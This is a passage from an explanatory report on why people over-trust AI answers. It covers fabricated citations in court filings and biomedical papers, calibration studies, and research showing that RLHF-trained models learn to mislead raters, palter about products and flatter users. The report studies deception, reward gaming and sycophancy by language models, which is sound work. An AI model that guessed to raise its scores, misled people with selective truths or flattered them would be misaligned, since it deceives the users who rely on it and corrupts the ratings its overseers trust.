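| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.08 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.13 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.17 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.21 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures suggest a milder conclusion. People who read the full reasoning accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and hardly more wrong ones. Each group made at most 200 judgements, so chance could account for much of the difference. Still, reasoning that a reader can partly follow may well be a better sign of a right answer than length alone. Even so, readers of the full reasoning accepted more than half of the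 wrong answers.

Explanations can also make people feel that they understand a system better than they do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

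There is less evidence on whether a human-like manner has its own effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then reconsidered some of them with advice. A conversation with an AI assistant changed their answers substantially more often than a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer. A conversation is more human-like than a hint, but it also contains arguments and replies to objections, so the experiment cannot show which of these made the difference. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, so resemblance to a person cannot fully explain why the AI was persuasive.

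### Why systems guess

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this stage would lead to invented facts even if the text contained no errors. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If a birthday appears once in the text or not at all, the model has little information about it but can still produce a plausible date. In a simplified setting, they prove that the rate of invented answers after this stage should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent an answer to at least about 20% of questions about birthdays. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it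 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues think that it often fails to do so because of how developers test their models. On most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Suppose that a model has a probability p of being right. Then its expected score is:

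- for answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- for saying "I don't know": 0

If a test does not deduct marks for wrong answers, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, so a model that is 5% sure should still answer. Students face the same incentive in exams marked this way.

The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is now:

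p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, and a model gains by answering only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. For a model that is 60% likely to be right, the rule works out as follows:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
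|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The same rule applies to a person deciding whether to believe an answer. In the earlier example of a system that was right 90 times in 100, accepting every answer stopped being worthwhile once each error took away more than 9 points, which is the penalty for a threshold of 0.9.

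Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". A follow-up by the same researchers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of the consequences. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would pick the model that misleads more people.

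This argument proves that guessing raises scores on such tests. It does not show how much of the guessing in real systems the tests have caused, and one result suggests that they are not the whole explanation. In the 2026 paper, the researchers stated the scoring rule in each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, including the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not enough. Where the rule was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for an error, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have done. Either training had made the models prone to guessing, or they overestimated their chances of being right.

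The website Live in the Future reports results for somewhat newer models on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. If these second-hand figures are accurate, such large differences suggest that developers have considerable control over how often their systems guess, even though they all face the same benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

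Guessing weakens one of the most useful signs a system could give, which is whether it answers at all. GPT-5.5 answers whenever it can do so correctly, but it also answers 86% of the time when it can't. The likelihood ratio of an answer is therefore 100 ÷ 86, or about 1.2. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so a user who sees that it has answered should raise her confidence from 57% to only about 61%. For a model with a hallucination rate of 36% rather than 86%, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.8, and her confidence should rise from 57% to about 79%.

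### Why guesses sound certain

Training may also contribute to the assured tone. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident and fluent answers to hedged ones, and models learn this preference in training. A plausible made-up answer can then receive more reward than an admission of ignorance. If so, training has encouraged the confidence and fluency that people use to judge reliability, in wrong answers as well as right ones.

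Some systems state their confidence as a number, which could be a better guide to reliability than tone. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap was wider on harder questions, because the models' confidence fell less than their accuracy did. A user who relied on the stated number would be most misled on the hardest questions.

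More accurate models do not necessarily state their confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, using a score that measures how far each stated probability was from the outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating suitably low confidence. But two models outscored the human tester, and larger models generally did better, so poor calibration is not inherent to the technology.

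Even a model whose average confidence matched its accuracy might not help users decide which answers to believe. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. The models differed reliably in their overall confidence, so stated confidence depended mainly on which model the user had asked. The task, judging an author's age, was narrow, and stated confidence may well be more informative on questions with clearer evidence.

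Asking a chatbot to assess its own answer raises a similar problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models expressed significantly more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers supplied by a user, whether or not the answers were right. The models were less overconfident when researchers presented the models' own answers as a user's. Someone who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" is therefore likely to get a more overconfident reply than someone who presents the chatbot's answer as their own.

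### Whether users learn from experience

People might adjust to chatbots, just as they learned to discount salesmen's assurances. Someone who acts on a chatbot's bad advice will presumably be more careful next time. If users learn how often confident answers turn out to be right, fluency and confidence will mislead them only for a while.

Jones and colleagues tested this reply. Their participants had five conversations with an AI assistant, each about a question in science, probability or logic that they had already answered. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

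With this feedback, people learned to follow the helpful assistants more often (67% of the time) than the unhelpful ones (21%). Without it, they followed the helpful assistants 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%, and the researchers conclude that a record of being right made no difference. Trust tended to start high and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors, rather than building gradually as assistants proved reliable.

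Earlier research on human advisers is slightly more encouraging. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people adapted to an adviser's quality without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. But people can only do this if they already know something about the subject, and they are most likely to consult a chatbot when they don't.

The experiments may exaggerate how hard it is to learn how reliable an assistant is, because five conversations are few and the participants were not allowed to look anything up. But they also made learning easier than usual, because an assistant that is always wrong is easier to detect than one that is right 90% of the time. A user who has five conversations with the latter and checks every answer still has a 59% chance of seeing no error (0.9⁵). Even with feedback, the first experiment did not clearly show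 that people were more influenced by an assistant that had been right half the time than by one that had always been wrong.

Experience with a mostly reliable system also improves calibration more easily than discrimination, because a user can learn how often her chatbot is right without learning what distinguishes its wrong answers. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) argue in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that users cannot tell which responses are errors, and so have to verify them. This is close to true for someone who sees only a fluent answer on an unfamiliar subject, but it is too strong as a general claim, since the participants who read DeepSeek R1's reasoning did somewhat better than chance.

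Errors are also most common on unfamiliar subjects. *PhantomBench* (2026) reviews evidence that models invent facts more often about concepts that are rare in their training data, and notes that rare, specialised terms are common in medicine and law. Users therefore get most of their feedback on questions where the system does well. A lawyer might test a chatbot on famous cases and find it right 90% of the time, then ask about an obscure doctrine on which it is right 20% of the time. If the answers are written in the same confident style, his experience with the famous cases will lead him to trust the obscure answer far too much.

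## Fabricated sources and sources that do not support the claim

Unlike fluent prose, a citation lets readers check an answer without relying on the chatbot that wrote it. Someone who doubts an answer about inheritance tax can follow its link to the tax authority's website and read the rule herself. But readers also treat citations as a sign of reliability without following them, and a language model can imitate a citation as easily as it imitates expert prose.

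In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court cases involving AI errors, explains why law is so exposed to fabricated sources. Legal citations always have the same format, so a model can easily fill the template with a case that never happened. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to find out whether one exists is to look it up.

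### Four ways a citation can fail

The cited work may not exist, like the court decisions invented by ChatGPT and cited in *Mata v. Avianca*. Anyone with access to a legal database can catch an invented case by searching for it. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee thinks programs could help by doing such searches automatically, but he doubts the whole problem has an easy technical fix.

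A failed search is strong evidence, but not proof, that a work does not exist. In a copyright case against the AI company Anthropic, its lawyers filed an expert's statement that cited a real paper under the wrong title and authors, which Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, had supplied. *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025) reports that the law firm called this an "honest citation mistake and not a fabrication". Someone who searched for the wrong title might well have found nothing and concluded that the paper did not exist.

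A citation can also attribute invented words to a real work. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 a Louisiana judge found seven quotations in a lawyer's brief that either did not appear in the decisions he cited or misrepresented them. A clerk had already caught invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and then filed the result without reviewing it. Looking up the decisions would not have exposed these errors, because the decisions were real. The judge had to compare the quotations with the original text.

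An unsupporting source is harder to catch, because the reader has to understand both the source and the claim. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, came across two examples while collecting nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. One answer recommended cutting taxes to fight inflation, but cited an article on how governments fight *deflation*. Another recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for adults aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. A reader can catch the first error from the article's title, but has to open the article to catch the second. A 40-year-old who didn't open it might wrongly decide that she needs no booster.

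Finally, the cited page may exist and support the claim but be machine-written itself. Something similar happened in *Mata*. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) records that when the court questioned the lawyers' cases, they submitted what they claimed were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. The copies agreed with the brief because the same system had invented both. A British prosecutor seems to have had a similar problem in 2026. According to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), she cited an imaginary precedent that apparently came from an AI-written answer in an internet search.

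If a chatbot and the page it cites both repeat something a language model made up, their agreement is not independent evidence. Machine-written pages can be accurate, but a page may give no sign that its claims were made up, so the reader has to find out who wrote it and where its facts came from.

| What is wrong with the citation | What a reader must do to catch it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | Search for it | Low, with access to a good database |
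| The quotation is false | Open the work and search for the words | Low to moderate |
| The work does not support the claim | Read the relevant part and understand it | Moderate to high |
| The page is machine-written | Trace its facts to an independent source | High, and sometimes impossible |

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 AI errors in court documents. Nonexistent cases made up 53%, misrepresented cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The analysis could include only errors that somebody had noticed, so it probably understates how often real cases fail to support what lawyers claim. Lee quotes the senior English judge Dame Victoria Sharp, who takes some comfort in the fact that fake cases and fake quotations "can be spotted". Her examples do not include misdescribed real cases,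 which a busy judge could more easily miss.

### How citations affect trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it cites sources. The researchers recruited 303 people online, who each asked ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences where necessary. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The researchers found valid citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer. Some participants instead saw random citations taken from other people's questions.

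Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance. GPT-4 wrote every answer before the researchers added citations, so even the valid citations were not the basis for the answers and cannot have made them more accurate.

In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Ding and colleagues also claim that random citations still raised trust compared with having none, but their evidence for this is weak. They estimate that having citations raises trust by 0.39 points and that trust falls by 0.27 if the citations are random, which leaves a gain of only about 0.13. They directly compared random citations with none only for answers whose citations participants had checked, and found no significant difference. They also treated each person's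 ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

Participants rarely checked citations. They could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Even this figure overstates checking, because seeing an address is much less than reading the page. About 42% of the people who received citations checked at least one during the experiment.

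Participants had less trust in the answers they checked than in the others. This correlation does not show that checking lowered their trust. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or they may have begun to doubt it after seeing the address. People who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less, perhaps because a web address alone did not make it obvious that the page was irrelevant.

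Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American participants. Each read the nine answers from Google, on subjects such as gun control and climate change, and rated them on a seven-point scale for accuracy, trustworthiness and similar qualities. Some participants saw the text labelled as AI-generated, either with or without references, and others saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result.

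Trust was only 0.04 points lower with the AI label, and this difference may be due to chance. When Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled participants between the groups at random, they got a difference at least as large 27% of the time. The label more clearly reduced people's willingness to share the answer with a friend, by 0.14 points.

Adding references to the AI answers raised trust by 0.09 points. Trust did not fall significantly when Li and Aral replaced one reference in an answer with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. They conclude that references raise trust even when invented or broken. Because they replaced only one reference per answer, the experiment mainly shows that readers overlook a single bad link. Readers might trust an answer less if all its references were invented. But participants had some opportunity to notice a bad link, since those shown references spent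 about six seconds longer on each page than those shown none.

The effects on trust in both experiments are small. A gain of 0.09 on a seven-point scale will not convince a sceptic. The low rate of checking is more worrying, because citations can protect readers from errors only if somebody checks them.

Li and Aral also tested uncertainty highlighting, which could help readers decide what to check. Participants learned that green marked statements for which Google had found similar content elsewhere, and that orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Participants trusted answers with only orange marks 0.34 points less than answers with both colours. If about half of the answers had only orange marks and half had both colours, participants trusted answers with both colours almost as much as unmarked ones.

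Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, but no participant saw an answer with only green marks. Some of the lost trust may also have been justified, because the researchers put the orange marks on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence. Participants rated whole answers, so the experiment cannot show whether they doubted the statements that warranted doubt, which discrimination would require.

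Both experiments took place in the spring of 2024. Readers have since become familiar with links in AI answers and may have grown more careful or more complacent.

### How much checking catches

Suppose that an answer has ten citations and that each has a 5% chance of being invented. A reader has a 10% chance of checking each one, which is close to the share of answers that Ding and colleagues' participants checked. Assume too that these chances are independent, and that checking an invented citation always exposes it. Then:

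- chance that at least one citation is invented: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%
- chance that the reader catches at least one: 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.10)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5%

The reader therefore notices a problem in only about one in eight of the answers that have one. Checking more helps, but slowly:

| Share of citations checked | Chance of catching an invented one | Chance that at least one goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
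| 10% | 5% | 37% |
| 50% | 22% | 22% |
| 100% | 40% | 0% |

Experience could make this reader overconfident. About eight of 20 such answers will contain an invented citation, but she will catch the problem in about one of them and may conclude that invented citations are rare.

These figures apply only to invented sources and to a reader who checks only whether each cited work exists. She will not find out that a real work fails to support the claim, however many citations she checks this way.

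Invented citations often come in clusters, which makes the worst documents easier to catch. In the American case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), 14 of 60 cited cases did not exist. Someone who looked up five of the 60 at random would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one of the 60 had been invented, the chance would have been about 8%. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose a writer who checked nothing, but they are also likely to miss a single invented citation.

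### Invented cases in court

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, as the first high-profile case of a lawyer relying on invented authorities in a brief. Hiltzik counted 99 cases in Charlotin's database in May 2025. A year later it had 1,455, and by 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

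The database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though it includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. As Charlotin told Hiltzik, "I can only cover cases where people got caught." The database's count is therefore a minimum, and it cannot show what share of all court filings contain such errors. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases then in the database were a tiny fraction of American litigation.

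The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. The latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin also adds older cases as he learns of them. Robert's figures imply about 944 cases from before 2026, but the January total was only 719, so some of those cases were apparently added later. Still, three quarters in a row without growth are a marked change from the previous year's steep rise.

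Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he does not regard invented citations as a major problem. He may be right, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully now that courts fine and embarrass those who don't. It is also possible that newer systems invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones. Courts find misdescriptions harder to catch, so new entries in the database would then fall faster than the actual number of citation errors.

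People without lawyers account for most of the known cases. LawDistrict put their share at 60% in the United States. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally puts it at 64% of his first 100 entries, which include suspected and disputed cases. These figures do not show that people without lawyers make more errors per filing than lawyers do. But people without lawyers have the most to gain from a chatbot's legal help, and many presumably lack the training to tell whether a real decision supports their argument.

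### Invented references in scientific papers

The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet* led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. His team checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases, and found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers.

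That is only about one reference in 24,000, so a reference picked at random from this literature almost certainly exists. But the rate has risen worryingly, from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 to 56.9 by early 2026, or about one for every 175 papers. The researchers suspect that language models are the main cause, but they do not rule out others, such as more activity by paper mills, which sell fake research papers.

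*Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that most of the affected papers contained only one or two fabricated references. One exception was a urology paper in which 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. All 18 closely matched the paper's narrow subject, so even a urologist who skimmed the list might not have noticed anything odd.

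Another team's estimate is far higher. Science and Culture's *In Science Research, a Plague of Phony Citations Generated by AI* (2026) reports that the team estimated 146,900 invented citations in 2025 alone, across four repositories. Three of the four mainly hold preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, and they cover many subjects besides medicine. The two figures also measure different things, since Topaz's team counted references it had flagged, while the other team estimated a total. Topaz calls his count a conservative underestimate.

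Topaz became interested in the problem after it happened to him. He told CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted an invented reference, which passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. He said such errors arise when an author states a fact and then asks AI for a citation to support it. The author did not learn the fact from the cited source. The claim may still be true, but a reader who sees the citation will think it has evidence that it lacks.

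When Topaz's team carried out its audit, publishers had not acted on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references, and had retracted or corrected the rest for other reasons. Such errors can persist even though a published paper has many readers, while often only one person sees a chatbot's answer. If 20 readers each independently checked 10% of a paper's references, the chance that at least one of them would check a particular reference would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). But each reader may assume that a reviewer has already checked, and those who do find an error may tell nobody.

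Fabricated references matter most when other people build on the paper that contains them. Review articles, which summarise the research on a question, had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. Doctors who write treatment guidelines rely heavily on reviews. If they cite a review whose claims rest partly on invented studies, their citation will pass any check that the source exists, because the review itself is real. Rock-Torcivia notes that the affected papers included 79 systematic reviews and 28 clinical trial studies.

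### Systems that search before they answer

Many systems now search for documents before they answer and then cite what they find. This should make nonexistent sources rarer, because the model has real documents to cite, but it can still link to the wrong page or misdescribe the right one. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how eight AI search tools cited news articles. eWeek's *Musk’s Grok 3 ‘94% Inaccurate’* (2025) reports that more than 60% of the answers had incorrect or misleading citations. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. Some tools invented links, while others credited an article to the wrong publisher or cited a copy of it on another site.

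All of those tools have newer versions, so the figures are a poor guide to today's error rates, but the different kinds of error are still informative. A link to a copied article may lead to exactly the right words, so a reader checking a fact may lose nothing. A credit to the wrong newspaper is worse, because she may believe the claim based on the reputation of a newspaper that had nothing to do with it.

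Specialised legal research tools also search before they answer. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. A lawyer who pays for a tool connected to a legal database might reasonably expect it not to invent cases, and so might read the real ones less carefully.

The problem of nonexistent sources may be nearly solved in the newest models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis reported by *Nature*, in which researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 on prompts that had revealed 50 known flaws in earlier language models. The newest models almost never cited academic works that did not exist. The analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, and Topaz cautions that people also use older models, but the result fits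 the decline in Charlotin's figures.

If this improvement lasts, a source's existence will become as weak a sign of a correct answer as polished writing, and readers will have to compare the source with the claim to learn anything from the citation.

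## Selective truths, flattery and answers shaped to please

A chatbot can mislead its users by leaving out works that count against its claims, even if every work it cites exists and supports them. This is a form of strategic framing, which means choosing and arranging statements, often true ones, to influence the reader rather than to inform her.

### Misleading with true statements

*Paltering* (2009), by Schauer and Zeckhauser, divides a lie into three parts: the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener comes to believe something untrue. A false statement made without that intent is an honest error. A palter has the same aim and effect as a lie, but its words are not literally false. Zeckhauser, who plays tournament bridge, could palter by mentioning that he reached the finals of a recent World Pairs Championship while leaving out that 10% of the pairs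 did so and that he usually does worse.

As Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues explain in *Artful Paltering*, paltering also differs from lying by omission because a palterer actively makes true statements to create a false impression, rather than only failing to provide information. A car dealer who never mentions the rust under a car has lied by omission. If a buyer asks about rust and the dealer replies that the car passed its inspection last month, he has paltered.

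Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that palters do more harm in total than lies, though they admit this would be hard to measure. A palter contains no false sentence, and the palterer can always claim that the listener misunderstood. Todd Rogers, whose team ran two pilot studies and six experiments with more than 1,750 participants, according to PsyPost, told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that people who palter consider it less wrong than lying, but that those who discover a palter "react as if you lied to them".

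Schauer and Zeckhauser treat paltering as intentional, so a chatbot can palter only if it can have intentions, which is disputed, as described earlier. Strategic framing requires only that something selects statements for their effect. That could be a company's instructions to its chatbot, or training that rewarded pleasing answers.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a treatment works. Ten equally good studies have addressed the question, and four favour the treatment while six do not. If the chatbot misreads two of the unfavourable studies and reports that six are favourable, it has made an error. If it reads all ten correctly and still claims that most are favourable, it has done what we would call lying in a person. It could also describe the four favourable studies accurately, link to each one and leave out the other six.

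Each study independently points the right way with probability 0.7. A favourable result is therefore 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, times as likely if the treatment works as if it does not. For an unfavourable result the likelihood ratio is 3/7. Starting from even odds, the reader should multiply these ratios together:

- all ten studies: (7/3)⁴ × (3/7)⁶ = (3/7)² ≈ 0.18, which is 16% confidence that the treatment works
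- the four favourable studies alone: (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6, which is 97% confidence

A reader who assumes the four studies are all the evidence there is will be almost certain of something that is probably false. Checking every citation would not reveal the problem, and might make her more confident, because all four studies exist and the chatbot describes them accurately. She would have to look for studies the answer left out, and nothing in the answer gives her a reason to do that.

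### Why training can favour persuasive answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This works well when raters can tell which answers are good, but otherwise the model can get high ratings for convincing answers even if they aren't good.

Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% of its answers overall. Approval could rise to 72% in either of two ways:

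- The model gets 80% of its answers right: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72%.
- It still gets 60% right, but raters now approve 60% of its wrong answers: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 72%.

Both changes raise the ratings equally, but the first leaves the raters' discrimination at 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, while the second halves it to 0.2. Users who judge answers as the raters do would also find the second model's errors harder to notice.

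Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found something like the second change in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with a standard version of this method and gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading test and by 18.3% on a programming test. Nobody had set out to make the models misleading. People with more time might have caught more errors, but users are often in a hurry too.

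Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a simulated shop in which an AI assistant recommends products. The shopper can see only the price, so she depends on the assistant for everything else. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about a feature the shopper wanted, and compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. This is how often the model claimed that the product had the feature:

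| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the model was about 7.4 times as likely to claim a feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. After training, it was about 1.4 times as likely. If a product was equally likely to have or lack the feature, the model's claim would have justified 88% confidence that the product had it before training, and 59% after. Yet satisfaction ratings rose, and more than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top score.

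The trained assistant also paltered more. Using another AI model as a judge, Liang and colleagues found 57.8% more paltering in the shop after training, and 7.9% more in a broader set of scenarios. Paltering also harmed shoppers' decisions nearly twice as much as it had before training, and more than unsupported claims did. A true statement about a product's strengths gives a shopper little reason to ask about its weaknesses, whereas she may discount a vague boast.

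This experiment shows what can happen when developers reward a model for the user's satisfaction before she has discovered what she bought. It doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots, whose developers use much larger models and also reward other things. But conflicts of interest had a similar effect on several commercial models without any new training. When the researchers told the models to serve both the user and a company, they made more misleading statements of every kind measured.

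### Flattery and trust

Sycophancy is another way to please raters. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 AI models in the study answered that the writer was not at fault in 51% of the cases.

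The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined they had written one of these posts and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how the participants with the flattering AI differed from the others.

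| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Participants often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair", about as often as other participants said this of the critical one, so they seem to have mistaken its agreement for an independent opinion. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility.

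These experiments compare an AI that agrees with one that disagrees, so they cannot show whether flattery raised trust or criticism lowered it. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been in the right, and the critical AI would have condemned even blameless participants. If the forum's verdicts were fair, the first experiment is better evidence of misplaced trust, because people gave more trust to the AI that was probably wrong.

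The differences in trust are modest, but they give developers little reason to make their chatbots less flattering. Cheng and colleagues point out that users who prefer flattery will return more often and give higher ratings, and training on those ratings could make the chatbot even more flattering. Users who notice the flattery might stop trusting the chatbot, but few people in these experiments seem to have noticed it.

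### False explanations and large numbers of claims

A persuasive answer also needs reasons, and false reasons can be very effective. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated the truth of 20 statements on a five-point scale. They then saw an AI system's verdict of true or false on each statement and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a short explanation generated by GPT-3, an early language model.

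Among participants who rated news headlines, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. False explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

That last result may partly reflect what people believed at the start. If someone already thinks a true headline is probably true, an honest explanation can't raise her belief much, but a false one can lower it a lot. Danry and colleagues also had not planned this comparison in advance, and they selected the explanations for quality. Their data may also contain mistakes. One trivia item they print as an example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive,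 although flight recorders are orange. The effect of adding an explanation to a wrong verdict on a headline is therefore the more convincing finding.

People believed false headlines less when the AI's explanation would not have supported its verdict even if the explanation were true. But scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect them. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

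In longer conversations, an AI system can give many more reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine.

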